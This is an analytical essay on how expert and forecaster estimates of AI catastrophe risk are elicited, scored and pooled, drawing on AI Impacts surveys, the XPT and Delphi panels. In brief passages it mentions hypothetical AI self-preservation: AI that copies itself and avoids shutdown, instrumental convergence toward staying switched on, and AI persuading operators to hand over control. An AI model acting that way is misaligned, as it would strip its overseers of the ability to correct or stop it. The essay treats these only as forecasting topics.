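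The models also agreed fairly well with people on some questions. Two human panels estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop malware successfully, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of the panels by only 5 points. But both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median, and their estimates for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

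Agreement within one of these panels is weak evidence, because five personas on one model are closer to one forecaster than to five. On a set of questions about ransomware, different specialists played by the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after seeing the summary. The same specialist played by different models stayed more than 4 points apart.

The more useful finding may be that models can expose a badly worded question. On the ransomware questions, the models' estimates of the ransom were far below the human experts'. Their written reasoning showed that most of the model panelists had multiplied the typical payment ($550,000) by the chance that a victim pays (30%), although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran the panel again, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6% of the human median.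 Reconvening a human panel to answer the reworded question would have taken weeks.

None of these tests involved a catastrophe, and the models' answers differed most from people's on long horizons and open-ended counts, which catastrophe forecasts also involve. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The resulting 10% adds little independent evidence, since the models learned from human writing that probably includes the debate over that survey.

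### Results from the main surveys and panels

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The table compares the new result with the other main estimates.

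| Study | When people answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| XPT, AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| XPT, superforecasters | June–October 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |
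| Delphi study of 272 experts | September–November 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophic outcome by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled in 14 months, but this may overstate how much opinion changed, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents move. In the newer survey, 51% of respondents across all three versions of the question gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median of the pooled answers would have been below 10%.

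Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. If an expert believes 6% and writes 5%, the expected loss falls by a sixth. If the expert believes 0.2%, writing 1% makes the expected loss five times larger, and writing 0% reduces it to zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts, exchanged arguments and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament paid those who wrote persuasive reasons. Few people changed their minds. The median expert ended with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster with 1%. This doesn't prove that discussion is useless on this subject, because former participants who commented on the announcement recalled slow comment threads and teams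 of mostly anonymous usernames, and one often waited more than a week for a reply.

Forecasts also varied enormously within each group, which the medians do not show. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer, and some people answered exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. A confidence interval around a group's median does not show this disagreement either, because it measures how precisely the researchers know the median opinion. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes, the upper end of that interval was only about twice the lower end. A larger sample would narrow it further without making anyone's forecast more accurate.

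The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* went through three Delphi rounds, seeing histograms of the panel's answers and anonymous comments from the previous round. They put the chance that false information from AI causes a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12.8%, and even with mitigations they put none of the 24 risks below 5%. Estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 in earlier forecasting tournaments ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the researchers point out that those tournaments set a far higher threshold for a catastrophe.

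The answer format may have contributed too. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who believes a catastrophe has a one-in-ten-thousand chance would have to give it 0.01 points. She is much more likely to write 0 or 1, and writing 1 instead of 0.01 raises the panel mean.

### Who answers and who doesn't

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 responded to its survey, and about 10% of those it wrote to responded to the next one. Low response rates are normal for large expert surveys, but the respondents' estimates may differ from those of the whole group. If the 10% who answer give a mean of 18%, and the other 90% would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for the whole group would be 6.3%.

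AI Impacts described the topic only vaguely in its 2023 survey invitations, so that researchers could not easily join or stay away because of their views on extinction. It also offered $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. In the journal version of the study, Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to answer.

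Other organisers had to recruit people who knew what they were volunteering for. About 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long prioritised AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the tournament's announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. In the Delphi study, 163 of the 272 experts were among the 826 people the researchers had invited directly or at a colleague's suggestion. The rest nominated themselves or came through professional networks, and the researchers acknowledge that such people may worry more than their peers.

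An audience at Harvard shows how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that in March 2026, before a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60% on nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered with 5%. Part of the gap may arise because the audience was also told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Collections of interviews have the same weakness. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, covers twelve interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Palisade acknowledges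 that it found people through its own contacts and that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say.

Selection can also lower the estimates. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid a career in building it, so they would be missing from a survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts also thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, and a bigger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

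### Percentages and odds

How people enter their answers can affect their estimates far more than who they are. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

The institute then questioned people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

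The second AI estimate is 600,000 times lower than the first. With the $340 trillion loss from the three-option example, a 2% risk means an expected loss of $6.8 trillion, and a 1-in-30-million risk means about $11 million. The $20 billion safety programme is worth far more than it costs under the first estimate and far less under the second.

Both formats influence people's answers. Someone who types a percentage tends to think of numbers from 1 to 99, and hardly anyone would volunteer "0.0000033%". Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents has very long odds in mind. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop, let alone which answer is closer to the truth. To separate the two effects, readers of the announcement proposed showing the same rare events as percentages, or asking for odds after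 showing only common events such as the roll of a die.

These respondents were members of the public, and experts may react less. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues add that a list of rare events is unlikely to lower the answers of the researchers in their survey radically, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Both arguments are reasonable, but even a much smaller drop than the one observed would change policy. If experts' answers fell by only a factor of 100, a 5% risk would become 0.05%, which is too low to justify the cost of the safety programme. The same employee said that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities and that the institute had begun a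 project on them. Until there is a result for AI experts, anyone who surveys them can ask half the panel for percentages and the other half for odds, and publish both medians.

### Predictions of other people's answers

Reports can also misrepresent answers that experts gave correctly. For an early LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress rather than as a predicted share of panelists.

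The share of a panel expected to call progress rapid differs from the probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. She correctly answers 20% for rapid progress, although she gives it no chance. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Readers noticed the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording. The 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress are predicted shares of a vote, so they cannot be used as weights for averaging the panel's catastrophe risks in the two scenarios.

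Asking about a vote makes sense because no official record will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", and the institute needs something to score forecasts against. In the XPT, where some forecasts could not be checked until 2100, it similarly paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. They may have been better forecasters in general, or they may only have understood the other participants well.

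### Whether experts hold a precise probability

Experts may form a probability only when someone asks for it, whereas all these protocols assume that they already have one in mind and that a careful question will bring it out. The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers some evidence that they form it when asked. Each respondent saw one of three randomly chosen versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for the general version, about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, but 10% for a narrower version that covered only catastrophes that happen because humans cannot control advanced AI.

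The median was higher for the narrower version than for the general one, which is incoherent because every catastrophe in the narrower version also counts in the general one. Different people answered the two versions, so no one gave contradictory answers, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the group given the narrower version was simply more pessimistic. The smaller 2022 survey gave the same medians. A likely explanation is that a specific story about losing control is easier to imagine than "future AI advances", and people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The third version added the words "within the next 100 years" to the general question, and the median stayed at 5%. Respondents may expect any such catastrophe to come within a century, or they may pay little attention to the time limit.

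The survey's questions about timing produced even larger gaps. The survey asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others for the chance of this happening by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

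However, experts' answers show some consistency. The medians on both extinction questions in the 2022 survey were the same a year later in a much larger sample, and few XPT participants changed their estimates after months of argument. At the Harvard talk, 60% of those who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates, while eight of the ten self-described experts kept theirs and the other two lowered them. XPT participants who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war.

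Most plausibly, many experts hold a stable but coarse judgement, such as "unlikely, but a serious possibility", and convert it into a number when a survey requires one. The number depends partly on the survey's wording and format. An organiser can measure how much by asking the same experts the same question in two formats, several weeks apart. If an expert answers 0.5% the first time and 2% the second, both figures favour the safety programme in the three-option example, so her imprecision doesn't change which policy is favoured. If she answers 2% and then 5%, the two figures favour different policies.

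## Checking whether the experts' numbers deserve trust

An expert can give nearly the same answer every time someone asks and still be far from the truth. People usually check her accuracy by comparing her past probabilities with what happened. She is calibrated if events to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone isn't enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

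### Scoring a forecast

Scoring rules reward forecasters for being informative as well as calibrated. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both. Here are two forecasts of rain:

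| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Brier 0.04, log 0.22 | Brier 0.64, log 1.61 |
| 99% | Brier 0.0001, log 0.01 | Brier 0.98, log 4.61 |

If the true chance of rain is 80%, the first forecaster's Brier score averages 0.16 and the second's about 0.20. Their log scores average 0.50 and 0.93. Both scoring rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

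Under the Brier score, reporting *p* when the true probability is *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the average penalty. A forecaster who says 60% when the truth is 70% therefore receives an extra penalty of 0.01. One who says 1% when the truth is one in a million receives an extra penalty of only 0.0001, although her estimate is ten thousand times too high and would inflate the expected loss in a policy calculation by the same factor.

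### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record cannot show whether they exaggerate small risks. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% when the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

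To see where these numbers come from, let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. Her reports are wrong only for the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. On those events she loses something like ε per forecast on the log score and ε² on the Brier score, so over all events she loses ε² and ε³. Luck moves the average of *N* scores by roughly 1/√*N*, and the gap between F and G stands out only when it is larger than that:

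$$N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8 \ \text{(log)} \qquad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^6} = 10^{12} \ \text{(Brier)}$$

These are orders of magnitude. With the constant factors included, they come to about two billion and two trillion.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of them would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and an organiser who could recognise those in advance could leave out the rest.

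We can also test such estimates more directly by counting how many of the events happen. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 non-events would already be evidence against her estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

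In practice they are still largely right, because lower probabilities take more questions to check. Equally strong evidence against a forecast of 0.1% would require about 3,000 non-events, and a forecast of 0.01% would require about 30,000. In the three-option example, the safety programme was worth its cost if the risk was above 0.059%. Checking forecasters near that threshold would take about 5,000 independent questions about rare events, but the whole XPT had only 172 questions of all kinds. Even a forecaster who passed such a test on bank failures and volcanic eruptions might misjudge AI.

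Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of rare events upwards. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, so one who is unsure has a reason to report the higher end of her range. They acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly, her best report is the mean of the range. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The mean is about 1%, a hundred times the lower figure. Reporting it does not distort an expected-utility calculation, because the mean is the correct input.

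### The first 38 results from the XPT

The XPT offers a real track record, although a short one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Among them were four questions about AI benchmarks. Three of these asked for the best scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The two groups gave these probabilities to what happened:

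| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by a wide margin. For the Olympiad result, a forecast of 2.3% has a log score of 3.8, and a forecast of 8.6% has a log score of 2.5.

Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The questions on climate technology help explain why the two groups were so close. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000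 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both these questions and the AI benchmarks, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Narayanan and Kapoor advised in 2024 that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer those of forecasting specialists, because earlier research had found domain experts less accurate. The specialists did worse than the domain experts on the four AI benchmarks, which weakens that advice.

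Knowledge and effort made some difference. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, roughly enough to move from the middle of the group to ahead of five people in six.

But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was probably a little better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Neither rule helps forecast a catastrophe without precedent. The no-change rule would score well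 until such a catastrophe happened, because it always puts the probability at zero.

The forecasters who were accurate in the short run disagreed about the long run, so a government has no shared view of theirs to adopt. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Skill may still matter for long-run forecasts, since 38 questions rank people only roughly and the noise could hide a moderate correlation. But track records cannot yet show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the true risk of extinction from AI. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

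### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 today. Forecasts of a policy's effect are even harder to score, because a government either adopts the policy or doesn't, and we never observe what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a substitute for scoring against outcomes, which is to recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median.

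People rewarded for matching each other's answers may all settle on an easy one. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0, or all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because nobody gains by changing only their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that one person always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

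A small model shows what else the method needs. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth θ with weight *a* and about matching the other forecasters' average *m* with weight *b*. Her best forecast is

$$f = \frac{a\,E[\theta] + b\,E[m]}{a + b}$$

where *E* stands for her own expectation. If all she has is her own unbiased evidence, and she assumes that the others have evidence of the same quality, her best guess at their average is also her best guess at the truth. The two expectations are then equal and she reports what she believes.

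In the first of two experiments, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the coming weeks, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, which measures how close forecasts are to actual outcomes. A second group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A third was told that nobody would score its forecasts. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

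The second experiment is closer to how a government would use the method. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Some later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Others found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy.

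The forecasters were much further off on the number of deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 for all of 2021, but there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. So two teams can agree closely and both be wrong. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference was small on average.

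Publishing the results of a reciprocally scored tournament can distort later ones. The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say, on its long-run questions and then published the medians. Narayanan and Kapoor object that anyone in a future tournament can now use those medians to guess the others' answers. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 3% but expects the other team to stay near 0.4%, roughly the published median. If she gives truth and matching equal weight, she will report the midpoint, 1.7%. If others reason the same way, the new median will stay too close to the old one, and readers may mistake the narrower spread for a growing consensus. Organisers can reduce the problem by also collecting private, unrewarded estimates and publishing both sets.

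### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion may not settle disagreements that scores can't. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, holding video calls and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The median concerned participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

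Even that narrowing had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the new attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. A lack of effort doesn't explain the result well, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments accurately.

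The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The answer should on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

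A small average shift can hide a large change under one of the possible answers. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic at 1% who sees a one-in-five chance that some crux comes true. Her forecast rises to 3.37% if it does and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't, so her average is still 1%, as it must be if she is consistent. In the three-option example, the restriction becomes the best choice above 2.9%. If the same thresholds applied to her forecast, the crux coming true would change the policy she should favour. A crux can therefore matter to a government even if it barely reduces the disagreement.

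Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

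The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants began from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. A forecasting question for 2030 cannot easily refute either starting point. The disagreement may also matter less for policy than it appears to from the numbers. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

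### Familiarity with AI safety research

Another possible explanation is that some experts haven't read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew four ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

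The people who knew the concept better were less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. A comparison of two groups looks more striking, as only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, against 41% of the rest.

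Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The survey can't establish that, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single safety fellowship, who would be both familiar with the concepts and worried about the risk, regardless of which caused the other. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the respondents shifted their views only slightly after reading a short article on AI risk. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence, and it counts against Field's suggestion, because its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their views.

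Still, the survey suggests that many "AI experts" are highly skilled at building AI systems but have never studied how those systems might cause a catastrophe. Their estimates reflect informed opinion about the technology but something closer to a first impression of the risk. Survey organisers could ask respondents how familiar they are with the main arguments about the risk and report the estimates separately for those who know them.

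### The reasons behind a probability

A forecaster without a relevant track record can still justify a probability by giving reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do this: counting similar past events, calculating from a tested theory, or relying on judgement.

Estimates of asteroid risk can combine the first two. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. People have proposed reference classes for AI too, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

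Even a large data set may not support a reliable estimate of events far more extreme than any it contains. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the frequency of attacks falls steadily as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But this extrapolation goes about seven orders of magnitude beyond the data. A slight downward curve in the trend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller, and new weapons could make it much larger. Data on deaths from AI are far scarcer, and those deaths involve systems unlike the ones that people fear.

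Theory helps less with AI than with asteroids. Researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on doubtful assumptions and don't address whether people could control such an AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons XPT participants gave and found them mostly speculative. In one scenario, AI persuades system operators to hand over control. In another, it cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. In a more hopeful one, it leaves to look for resources in space.

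This is a fair description of the evidence, and it should make anyone wary of the second digit in a figure like 0.38%. But it doesn't show that a probability for an unprecedented event is meaningless. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends such probabilities and discusses questions such as whether people will land on Mars before 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that defence.

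### Why state a number at all

Numbers help show where people disagree. If the participants in the adversarial collaboration had described the risk only as "low" and "serious", they might never have found that they agreed about powerful AI by 2100 and disagreed about what came after it. Critics can also score numerical forecasts of nearer events. For example, they can use the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold to measure how much the result surprised them.

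Policymakers who leave out the number still make an implicit judgement about the risk. If the government in the three-option example rejects the safety programme because the risk is unknowable, it acts as though the risk were below 0.059%. It may have other grounds for the rejection, such as a view of what justification a state owes the public. But if it is comparing costs and benefits, it has taken a position on which side of the threshold the risk lies, and others can't check that position because the government hasn't written it down.

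Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. If so, no probability of catastrophe, however high, would justify a restriction. But their belief is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

Experts' estimates can also be too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss reasons estimates might be too high, such as the tendency of people who think AI is powerful to take up AI research. They deliberately leave out reasons for underestimates, because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. titotal adds modesty as another cause of overestimates. In titotal's example, an imaginary friend called Ed gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because he knows little about volcanoes and thinks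 a lower figure would be arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high.

But people also tend to assume that the future will resemble the past, which makes their estimates too low. Splitting an event into steps can have the same effect. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, and Silver later admitted his figure had been far too low. More recently, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

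Overestimating or underestimating the risk can be expensive. In the three-option example, a government that believes the risk is 5% when it is really 0.01% imposes the restriction and loses about $2 trillion compared with doing nothing. If it believes the risk is 0.01% when it is really 5%, it does nothing and loses about $3.1 trillion in expectation compared with imposing the restriction.

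## Combining many estimates into one

A government that asks a panel of experts for the probability of a catastrophe gets a list of numbers, but an expected-utility calculation needs a single *p*. No one can yet tell from track records whom to believe about long-run AI risk, so the government has to combine the answers by a fixed rule, which is called pooling. The rule hardly matters when experts roughly agree. If one says 15% and another says 20%, their mean is 17.5%, and the main alternative to the mean gives 17.4%. But experts' answers about AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and then the choice of rule can determine which policy the calculation favors.

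### Four rules and a panel of five

The median is the middle answer once the analyst has sorted them (or the midpoint of the two middle answers). Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities *p*₁ to *p<sub>n</sub>*:

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i$$

The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1. They are usually equal, though an analyst can also base them on how well the experts do on test questions, as in Cooke's method.

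Logarithmic pooling works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the experts' odds and takes the *n*th root, which gives the geometric mean of odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

Extremising moves a pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. In the simplest version, the analyst raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. With *a* = 2, a pooled 20% becomes 5.9%, and a pooled 80% becomes 94%.

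Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 25%. In the three-option example, doing nothing new was best if the risk was below 0.059%, the safety programme was best between 0.059% and 2.9%, and the restriction was best above 2.9%.

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2% | Restriction |
| Median | 1% | Safety programme |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.70% | Safety programme |
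| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with *a* = 2 | 0.005% | Nothing new |

The same five answers can therefore support any of the three policies. If 6.2% is the right figure, choosing the programme instead of the restriction costs about $2.3 trillion in expectation. If 0.70% is right, choosing the restriction instead of the programme costs about $1.5 trillion.

Published studies combine estimates in different ways. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports medians for most questions, while MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the Delphi study of 272 experts, shows mean probabilities of catastrophe. A median from one study and a mean from another may differ greatly even if the two panels hold the same opinions.

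### Zeros and outliers

Suppose the most optimistic of the five experts answers 0% instead of 0.01%. The median is still 1% and the mean is still 6.2%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to zero, because multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other four said. No safety measure would then be worth any money. If one expert instead answers 100% and none answers 0%, the combined estimate rises to 100%. If the panel contains both a 0% and a 100%, the geometric mean of odds is undefined.

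Analysts usually avoid this problem by replacing each zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. In this panel, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled probability of 1.7%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 0.28%. Replacing it with one in ten billion gives 0.045%, which is low enough that the government should do nothing new. An expert who writes "0%" has probably never considered whether she means one in a million or one in ten billion.

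The mean is instead sensitive to high answers. The expert who says 25% adds five percentage points to the mean, so the government would impose the restriction even if the other four all said zero. A respondent who misread the question or exaggerated to force action could have the same effect.

One remedy is trimming, or dropping the highest and lowest answers before pooling. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, did this with seven forecasts for each step of a nuclear risk estimate. In the five-expert panel, trimming lowers the mean to 2.0% and raises the geometric mean of odds to 0.80%, and the programme is the best option with either figure. Trimming protects against careless answers, but it also discards the expert who says 25%, who may be the only one to have understood the danger.

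### The case for the mean

The mean is the right rule if the decision-maker believes that one of the experts has the right probability and gives each an equal chance of being that expert. The overall probability is then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} P(i \text{ is right})\,p_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i$$

which is 6.2% for this panel.

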